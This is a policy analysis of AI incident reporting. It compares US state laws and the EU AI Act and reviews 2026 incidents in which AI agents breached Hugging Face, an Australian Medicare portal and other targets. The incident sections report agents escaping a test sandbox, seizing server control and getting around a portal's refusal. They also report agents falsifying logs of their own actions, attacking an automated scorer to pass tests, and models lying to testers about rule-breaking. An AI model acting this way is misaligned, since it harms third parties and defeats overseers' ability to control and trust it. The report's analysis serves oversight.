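OpenAI and Anthropic have gone beyond exchanging warnings and tested each other's models. Mint reported that in a 2025 exercise, Anthropic's models were more likely to deceive testers by denying they had broken rules, while OpenAI's were more likely to help with requests that could cause real-world harm. Each company's models had a weakness its rival could point to, which is some evidence against the idea that companies share only what flatters them.

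In September 2026 the two companies were negotiating a legally binding agreement to do this again, according to Mint, which cites The Information. Each would get access to the other's commercial models through the API that software developers use. Neither would keep the other's data after testing.

Cross-testing, in which AI companies test each other's models, partly solves the problem of companies controlling the evidence against them, because a rival has the skill to find faults and less reason than the developer to overlook them. The rival might exaggerate the faults, but the developer could check the findings and reply. A greater danger is that the two companies will be lenient with each other, since each knows the other will test its models too.

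The proposed agreement would still be part of a voluntary regime. A binding contract would make it harder for either company to withdraw partway through, but only the other company could enforce it.

Limiting rivals' tests to commercial models is a more serious problem. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 used an unreleased prototype as well as another model. A rival testing only the models OpenAI sold could not have examined that prototype.

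### Plans for a standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published an essay calling for a US-led standards body for AI. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* describes the proposed body as a public-private partnership or self-regulatory organisation with federal oversight, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel firms that break them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

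The comparison matters because federal law requires nearly all brokers that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion puts a firm out of that business. An AI body with the same powers would need a similar law, because developers could otherwise leave when they disliked a ruling. The published accounts of Hassabis's plan give no date or condition for making membership compulsory.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote that month that the company would work on voluntary standards "with or without government support", and that these would complement mandatory federal safeguards, not replace them.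 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has backed a formal process for disclosing significant AI incidents to government, Mint reports.

Lau and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report from July that the Trump administration was considering a similar body, an independent regulator modelled on FINRA that would vet AI models with advice from industry. A developer that expected this might well prefer to help design a voluntary body first. It would then have an incentive, as in Lyon and Maxwell's model, to do just enough to make the regulator seem unnecessary.

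### Proposals for a sharing centre

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security and similar to those that banks and other industries already have. Such a centre would collect and distribute warnings, whereas a standards body would mainly set rules.

Security specialists also favour a system of this kind. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields ranked ways to improve AI security. They ranked dedicated systems for sharing information about threats, incidents and lessons second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI assets, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The ranking does not show whether companies would contribute to such systems.

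Two proposals from July 2026 cover parts of the task. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a voluntary reporting system for AI safety incidents and a framework for testing models before release. The White House also announced Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse mentioned earlier. According to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, it coordinates efforts to scan for software vulnerabilities, confirm them and distribute patches. It deals with weaknesses that AI can find in ordinary software, so a developer whose own model misbehaved would have little reason to use it.

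An AI centre could also come to depend on a few contributors, as the government's cyber threat system did. There are so few frontier developers that if one or two withdrew, the centre could have very little to share about the most capable models.

### The antitrust dispute

Felstead examines whether cooperation on AI safety could break American antitrust law by limiting output, fixing prices, dividing markets or exchanging commercially sensitive information.

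Two developers might learn from each other that their next models could help someone make a biological weapon. Each would be acting on its own judgement if it separately decided to delay its release, but if they agreed to delay together, a court might see two competitors restricting output, even if their real motive was safety. Mondaq makes a similar distinction, treating incident reports and defensive techniques as safer and investment in training as riskier.

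Lawyers have other reasons for caution. In 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, published guidelines recognising that collaboration between competitors can benefit consumers. Felstead notes that this was their joint position only until 2024. New guidance would help, but it would govern only the agencies' decisions to bring cases. State governments and private companies can also sue, and Mondaq warns that aggressive private litigants might still sue.

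OpenAI's view that its current talks need no waiver fits this distinction, because the talks appear to concern safety cooperation rather than an agreement to slow development. Amodei, by contrast, asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would cover far more than information sharing.

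FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was concerned that the largest AI developers could keep smaller competitors out by using safety rules and an antitrust exemption that lets them cooperate. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he told an audience in September. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies share his concern.

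The Justice Department was more accommodating but did not support an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust work, offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern, and the department was considering updated guidance. An existing procedure also lets a company ask whether the department would challenge a planned collaboration. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that options like these leave companies more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

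The Forum's agreement supports that view for technical warnings. Its members have shared vulnerabilities without a special exemption for AI, though they needed about a year to prepare. The agreement is much weaker evidence for sharing information about capabilities, because the Forum has published no example of members doing so successfully.

Some opponents confuse antitrust with liability for harm. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged Congress not to give AI developers a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for". An antitrust waiver for safety conversations would not in itself protect a developer from a lawsuit by someone its model had harmed. But FedScoop notes that OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for such harms, so Bessent's suspicion had some basis. The two issues will be hard to separate politically if the same companies seek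 both kinds of protection.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law was enough or whether companies needed clearer guidance.

### The Banks-Schiff exemption

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrower exemption. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reports that the proposal would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The 2015 cyber law already exempts sharing cyber threat indicators, so the proposal would probably matter most for information about loss of control and biological threats.

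As described, the exemption covers sharing information but not jointly deciding to delay a model, which is the legally riskiest form of cooperation. It might still reassure a cautious company lawyer, but like the 2015 law, it would make sharing less risky without penalising companies that don't share.

Reports differ on what happened to the proposal. Bloomberg's source said in September that it had become part of the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, wrote that senators had secured it earlier in the year, before further negotiations. This suggests that its place was no longer certain. The bill's final text was still not public in early December. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes three measures on chip technology that negotiators had agreed to include, but does not mention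 the antitrust exemption.

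## Laws that compel AI developers to report

Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information by choice. But for almost 15 months, the federal government required American developers to report on their most powerful models before anything had gone wrong.

### The 2023 order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure supplies for national defence, to demand information from AI companies. A company that was training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department:

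- what it was training or planning to train, and how it protected the process from attack
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that someone would need to copy the model, and how the company protected them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave.

This was compulsory information sharing, because developers had to report whether or not an incident had occurred. It resembled Kolt and colleagues' proposal for reporting training runs to government.

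In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. The rule was still unfinished when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. A president can revoke a predecessor's order alone, but repealing a statute takes a vote in Congress. However, NHTSA's crash reporting order, which also created a duty without a new statute, survived the same change of government.

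No federal requirement has replaced the 2023 duty, although members of Congress have introduced bills. In September 2026 CNA reported that no federal law generally required developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. A company that found such behaviour in testing might have no clear obligation to tell the public.

### Four laws compared

The European Union and three US states have passed laws that require AI developers to report. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. California was the first of the states, with SB 53 in September 2025. New York followed that December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it rewrote in March 2026. Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

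The state entries in the table come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary of the final bill by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the same deadlines and penalties.

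| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Reportable event | "Critical safety incident" (four kinds) | Same as California | Same as California | "Serious incident" (four kinds of harm) |
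| Near misses | Only some cases of deception by a model | Same as California | Same as California | No |
| Internal use | Yes, if the event meets the definition | Same as California | Same as California | Unclear for models not yet on the market |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
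| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt | Exempt | Officials must protect business secrets |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents | No provision in the act | Similar to California | Protects people who report breaches they learn of through work |
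| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Reporting duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |

The three states require every frontier developer to report, but they can fine only "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trained a model above the threshold would be legally required to report incidents but would face no fine under these acts if it failed to do so.

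### What the states count as an incident

All three states use the same definition. A critical safety incident is any of these:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped to make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
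3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three kinds of reportable incident require harm. If a foreign spy copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have no duty to report the theft until someone was hurt. Reports of the second kind add little warning, because officials would probably hear about a disaster of that size from the news first.

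Only the fourth kind covers near misses. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* gives the example of a model that lies about how well safety controls are working during routine testing. If an agent instead escapes its test environment through an unrepaired software flaw, without deceiving anyone, and nobody is injured, the developer does not have to report it unless the escape amounts to a catastrophe. The developer also has to judge whether a deception "materially" increased the risk, and nobody outside the company is likely to see the evidence.

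According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, Californian officials concluded that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold. GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use.

The state laws partly cover internal use. An incident report must indicate whether the incident involved it, and large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Of the rules still in force, this summary requirement is the closest to the 2023 order, because it requires information before any harm occurs. It is much weaker, though, because the state receives only a summary and the developer can choose another reasonable schedule in California, or agree on one with the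 office in New York.

### The wider definition New York dropped

New York's RAISE Act, as originally passed, covered many near misses. Developers had to report events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, even if it had not yet done so. Examples in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* include a model acting autonomously without a user's request and unauthorised access to a model's weights. The National Law Review adds critical failures of technical or administrative controls, and notes that the law prohibited retaliation against employees who disclosed serious risks.

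The March 2026 amendment replaced this definition with California's and removed the protection for employees. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the original limits as $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

The amendment also changed the date the act takes effect. The original act would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law, by the end of March 2026. New York would then have already required AI developers to report near misses when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

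New York's law still lets its new office adopt further reporting rules without waiting for the legislature, including rules on information developers must provide after an incident. California's act has no equivalent for incidents. It requires a state department to review each year whether the definitions of frontier models and developers need updating, but this review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

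### When the clock starts and who hears

California's 15-day deadline and the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois start at different moments, which widens the gap between them. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident. The 72 hours can start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot delay reporting by keeping an internal investigation open until it is certain of every detail.

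If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This authority may differ from the office that receives ordinary reports.

State officials can pass reports to other parts of government, but none of the three acts sets up a way to warn other developers. They will have to rely on annual reports of anonymous, combined information, which California will publish from 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. These may be of little help, since developers need to be warned within days about a jailbreak that works on several models.

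Members of the public can also report incidents, which gives the states a channel like the one Dixon and Frase proposed. Officials must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional.

California and Illinois also rely on employees to report problems. Both states prohibit retaliation against staff who manage the risk of critical incidents when they report that they reasonably believe the company has broken the state's act or poses a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on what the company has done in response. An engineer who finds a problem outside their own job has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

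### Europe's binding duty and voluntary code

The EU's definition of a serious incident covers a wider range of harm. It includes any incident that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A cyberattack that caused $100 million of damage and hurt nobody would fall far below California's $1 billion threshold but could well count as serious harm to property under the EU definition.

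The AI Act doesn't say how many days "without undue delay" allows. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted with contributions from companies and others, supplies the numbers. Its deadlines for a first report run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement:

- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
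- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

The developer then updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The five-day category matters most for comparison with the states because it applies even if the theft hurt no one.

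The Act requires companies to report serious incidents whether or not they sign the voluntary code. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. One that doesn't sign has to show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still report serious incidents, but it isn't bound by the code's fixed deadlines.

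This arrangement is close to the one Schuett and colleagues recommend, in which a broad compulsory principle comes first and more specific practices are developed around it. Experts can revise a code more easily than legislators can amend a regulation, and companies have a reason to help because they need a way to prove compliance.

The EU also set a date for moving from requests to penalties. The reporting duty began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine general-purpose model providers for another year. During that year a developer risked little by not reporting, but it knew exactly when fines would become possible, and no minister or parliament had to make another decision first. That made the consequence of not reporting much more certain than the consequence car makers faced in 1999, when the European Commission promised to propose a law if they missed their target.

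Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to:

- demand documents and information from a provider
- obtain access to a model and evaluate it
- require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model
- fine a provider for breaking its duties, refusing access, or supplying incomplete or misleading information.

The last power addresses partial reports like those Cruise filed. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

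European law has gaps too. The Act's duties mostly attach to models on the market, so it is less clear what a developer must report about an unreleased prototype. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

### What a $1 million fine can deter

Under Laube and Böhme's simplest condition, a company reports an incident only if that costs no more than the expected penalty. California's maximum fine is $1 million. If a concealed incident has a 10% chance of discovery, the expected fine is at most

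0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000.

A company guided only by this calculation would conceal any incident that cost more than $100,000 to report. A company that is caught also bears the cost of disclosure on top of the fine, but including this raises the limit only to about $111,000. Losing one large customer could cost far more. If reporting would cost a developer $10 million, a $1 million fine would make reporting worthwhile only if the chance of discovery were at least about 91%.

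The table applies the same 10% chance to other maximum fines. The EU row assumes a developer with worldwide annual turnover of €20 billion.

| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine at a 10% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $100,000 |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | $300,000 |
| New York's original act, first offence | $10 million | $1 million |
| EU AI Act | €600 million | €60 million |

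These are upper limits, and regulators may impose far less, as NHTSA did with Cruise. But one concealed incident in California could involve several violations, because a large developer can also face a fine for breaking its own published safety framework or for making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Three violations would raise the expected fine to at most $300,000.

The sum leaves out most of what a large company would fear from exposure. People harmed by the incident could sue, and evidence of a cover-up would hurt the company in court. Customers and investors might leave. According to CNA, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that conceals known dangers while advertising its safety. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Concealment could also lead to a stricter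 law, as the incidents of 2026 may still do in California.

Whistleblowers could also raise the chance of discovery well above 10%. Suppose ten employees know about an incident and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The expected Californian fine would then be up to $400,000. In practice colleagues influence one another, so a loyal or frightened team might all keep quiet.

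Most of these other consequences also depend on someone discovering the unreported incident. Concealing an attack on another company, which the victim may notice, is therefore riskier than concealing an incident that leaves traces only in the developer's own logs. Illinois comes closest to requiring someone to look for unreported incidents. From 2028, large developers there must pay for an annual independent audit. As engrossed, however, the bill requires auditors to check compliance with its section on safety frameworks, and the duty to report incidents is in another section. An auditor examining how a company responds to incidents might find one it never reported, but the bill doesn't clearly require auditors to search for them.

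### Objections to compulsory reporting

Companies that could be fined for failing to report may report every doubtful event, as critics of CISA's proposed cyber rule warned. This is unlikely under the current state laws, which define reportable events so narrowly that agencies may receive almost no reports. The risk would grow if legislators added near misses. Even then, if ten developers each reported one event a week, an agency would receive 520 reports a year. At four hours each, reviewing them would take 2,080 hours, or about one year of work for a full-time employee. Properly investigating the most serious events would take much longer, but the agency could save time by accepting monthly summaries of minor ones, as NHTSA does for minor crashes involving automated driving.

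A second objection is that lawyers will find ways to avoid reporting. A company's lawyers might limit an internal investigation so that it never establishes the facts that would make an incident reportable, or describe a deception as not "material". The state laws do little to discourage this. They exempt reports from public records requests, but they don't bar the state from using a report against the company that filed it. In Illinois, reports go directly to the attorney general, the official who can sue. The FAA made a similar mistake with its first reporting programme for pilots.

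GovAI responds by proposing to test safe harbours for early and candid reports, and to specify what data developers must preserve. Preserving data would limit the lawyers' freedom, because investigators could later compare a report with the logs. As in aviation, the safe harbour could exclude the most serious events. The objection therefore supports adding a protected channel more than it supports abolishing the compulsory one.

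Conflicting state rules have attracted the most political attention. Jacobs reports in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* that Senator Ted Cruz called a patchwork of state standards "cataclysmic". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the 72-hour deadline in New York's law makes it another unique standard. According to IAPP, a White House order sought to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding.

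The incident-reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois seem to conflict little. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York and California use the same definition of catastrophic risk and require identical safety frameworks. A developer that reports an incident to all three states within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard. Each law also lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal standard if the state designates one. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal standard that required independent audits.

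State laws could become a patchwork if states start changing their definitions separately. New York's office can add requirements, and California is considering its own. Companies now benefit from consistency between the laws, but that consistency came partly from New York giving up its broader definition.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, argued that SB 53 would divert companies' resources to "hypothetical risks" instead of demonstrable harms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). That criticism may be fair for the safety frameworks, but it applies poorly to incident reports, because three of the four reportable events require actual harm. The report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use.

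The objection about weak agencies is stronger. California and Illinois assigned the review of reports to emergency management bodies, and New York assigned it to an office inside its financial regulator. The acts don't give these offices any power of their own to inspect a developer's logs or interview its engineers, so a short statement from the company may be their only evidence. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, and that money could pay for specialists.

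Bommasani and colleagues point out that a reporting system can reveal risks that existing regulators already have authority to deal with, so the office that receives a report doesn't always need powers of its own. A report about an attack on a hospital's computers, for example, could go to a health regulator. This works less well when a model evades its developer's controls and harms nobody, because that may fall outside every existing regulator's authority.

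### What California has received

California's law has been in force since January 2026, but the state does not appear to have published a count of reported incidents. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) explains the duty to send summaries of internal risk. Cal OES must produce annual incident reports from 1 January 2027. A report of zero incidents would not show that the year was safe, because the law's narrow definition of an incident might have excluded events that occurred.

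Secrecy makes it hard even for legislators to tell whether AI companies are following state law. State lawmakers told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that this was "unclear". CalMatters (2025) had already noted that the act's transparency measures did not provide full public visibility. Publishing the number of reports each month, without their contents, would answer part of this criticism with little risk of revealing secrets.

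California had not announced any condition for replacing voluntary practices with a law before it passed SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, then asked experts for advice and signed SB 53 a year later. The law's preamble gives some support to the view that voluntary practices develop into legal requirements. It says that the leading developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. Incident reporting had no similar history of voluntary adoption, judging by the Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers.

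The proposed expansion of California's reporting law followed the incidents of 2026. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the events companies must report, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). By then OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, were calling for a stronger SB 53, Mission Local reported. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations, released on 18 November, would expand incident reporting, require independent testing at every stage of a model's development, and let the state order an emergency shutdown. They still need legislation. Until it passes, a developer in California that loses control of a model has no duty to tell the state, even if the model breaks into another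 company's computers, as long as nobody is hurt, the damage stays below $1 billion and the model did not deceive its developer.

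## Who was told about the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but this did not trigger any duty to notify California. In several incidents that year, including this one, AI agents accessed systems their developers had not meant them to. The victims, governments and the public learned of these incidents at very different times, usually because someone chose to tell them.

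### Who made each incident public

*Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Meta and Google disclosed incidents from tests run by a contractor they shared.

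*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two more incidents that Anthropic disclosed in October. In one, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice visa form submitted 20 incomplete applications to the real State Department website. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

| Case | Event | Developer noticed | Affected party told | Government told | Made public | First to disclose |
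|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | Unknown | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Victim |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 18 June | August, day unknown | 10 September | 10 September | 24 September | Victim |
| OpenAI and a German website | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September | Press |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Developer |
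| Meta's contractor tests | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Late July or early August | Developer |
| Google's contractor tests | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 24 September | Developer |
| Anthropic's visa forms | May and August | Unknown | By October | By October | October | Developer |
| Anthropic's false police tip | July | Late September | Early October | Early October | October | Developer |

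In three of these cases the affected party was a public body, so telling the victim also meant telling a government.

Developers were the first to disclose most of the incidents in the table, but the table can include only incidents that somebody made public. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped containment, and warned that Google DeepMind, Meta and others might have incidents they had not disclosed. Google and Meta both disclosed incidents within about two months.

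The press revealed the German case. Mission Local credits Reuters with linking OpenAI to the agents that hijacked the website in May. Government testers have also found incidents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside study of the Hugging Face attack, cites a UK AI Security Institute report on unsanctioned behaviour during the institute's own cyber tests.

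Hugging Face announced the July attack five days before OpenAI did, without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company had also reported the attack to law enforcement. Its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their records, so OpenAI could probably not have stayed anonymous for long. OpenAI's announcement is therefore weaker evidence of voluntary disclosure than it first appears.

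Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own cases within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The announcement may have led them to search their logs, or made an admission less embarrassing. Either way, the timing fits the earlier point that companies have little reason to disclose first.

### Late detection and late notice

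A developer may take months to notice an incident, or may notice it and tell no one for months. A reporting deadline that starts on discovery can shorten only the second delay.

OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that, according to the government, the company had known since August. OpenAI therefore took 44 to 74 days to notice the breach and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. A deadline of 72 hours after detection would have cut the total to 47 to 77 days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the late notice, but late detection caused at least half the delay.

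OpenAI sent its notice to a general email inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The agency later referred the matter to the government's cybersecurity centre. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show there were also delays within the government. The Frontier Model Forum warned about this kind of unclear responsibility for receiving reports.

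The government was no better than the developer at detecting the incident. Its portal refused the agent's first requests, but the government did not notice that the agent then found a way around the restriction. Albanese said the investigation would examine why it had not noticed.

Anthropic's false police tip followed a similar pattern. The company took about two months or more to detect it, then told the police within a couple of weeks. The police criticised the delay, most of which came before Anthropic knew there was anything to report.

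In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI gave notice quickly once it understood what had happened. It connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and the public the next. But the technical report that OpenAI later published describes several earlier warnings:

- Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting forbidden access to the internet.
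- On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents that were using an internal software server to communicate and to reach other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July staff found evidence that agents had gained administrator control of that server. They took it offline and made repairs, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

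On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were the attackers.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not recognise the significance of the agents' communication in early July. It also says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. No outsider has confirmed this, but OpenAI has identified the right problem, because a company can't report what its staff have seen but not understood.

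### What California and the EU heard

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

According to KQED, the law did not apply because the attack neither injured anyone nor caused catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

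The first reason rules out three of the law's four kinds of incident. Whether the second applies is less clear, because the exclusion covers only deception by a model in tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, was designed to measure hacking. METR found that agents had also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts it examined contained falsified entries.

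The experiments were small, and OpenAI or the state could reasonably have concluded that they did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. But METR published its findings 16 days after the hearing, so legislators heard that the attack fell below the threshold before the public had the evidence most relevant to the one category that might have applied.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the attack. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody can test how officials would have applied SB 1047 because it never became law.

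GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the attack. The date and contents of the notice do not appear to be public, so it is hard to judge whether OpenAI met a legal duty or volunteered the information. An unreleased model carried out most of the attack, and it is unclear how far EU law covers such models. But METR attributes about 5% of the agents involved to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The involvement of a released model gave OpenAI a stronger reason to treat the attack as reportable.

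KQED reported that OpenAI also told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. Officials may therefore have known more than the public. California's reports are confidential too, so the lack of a public report under one of these laws does not prove that a company told no one.

### What the voluntary investigations revealed

In August, OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published separate accounts of the attack. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked together at OpenAI's offices for six days.

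OpenAI's report includes facts that nobody outside the company could have discovered, such as the decision on 27 June not to stop the test. The Frontier Model Forum has published no admission of this kind. But OpenAI published these facts after its role had become known, while Congress was scrutinizing it and California's attorney general was investigating it.

OpenAI had described its agents in the attack as looking for answers to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. A remedy that only hides the answers more carefully would not stop agents from attacking the scorer.

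OpenAI's cooperation also improved the investigation. The researchers began with about 285 transcripts, the records of what individual agents thought and did. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much larger set, and they examined about 1,300 in all. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

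Several limits remained:

- OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the first signs in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.
- The researchers agreed to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, or the quality of the company's investigation and planned repairs.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR could describe the terms of the investigation and indicate whether anything important was missing. It says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes.
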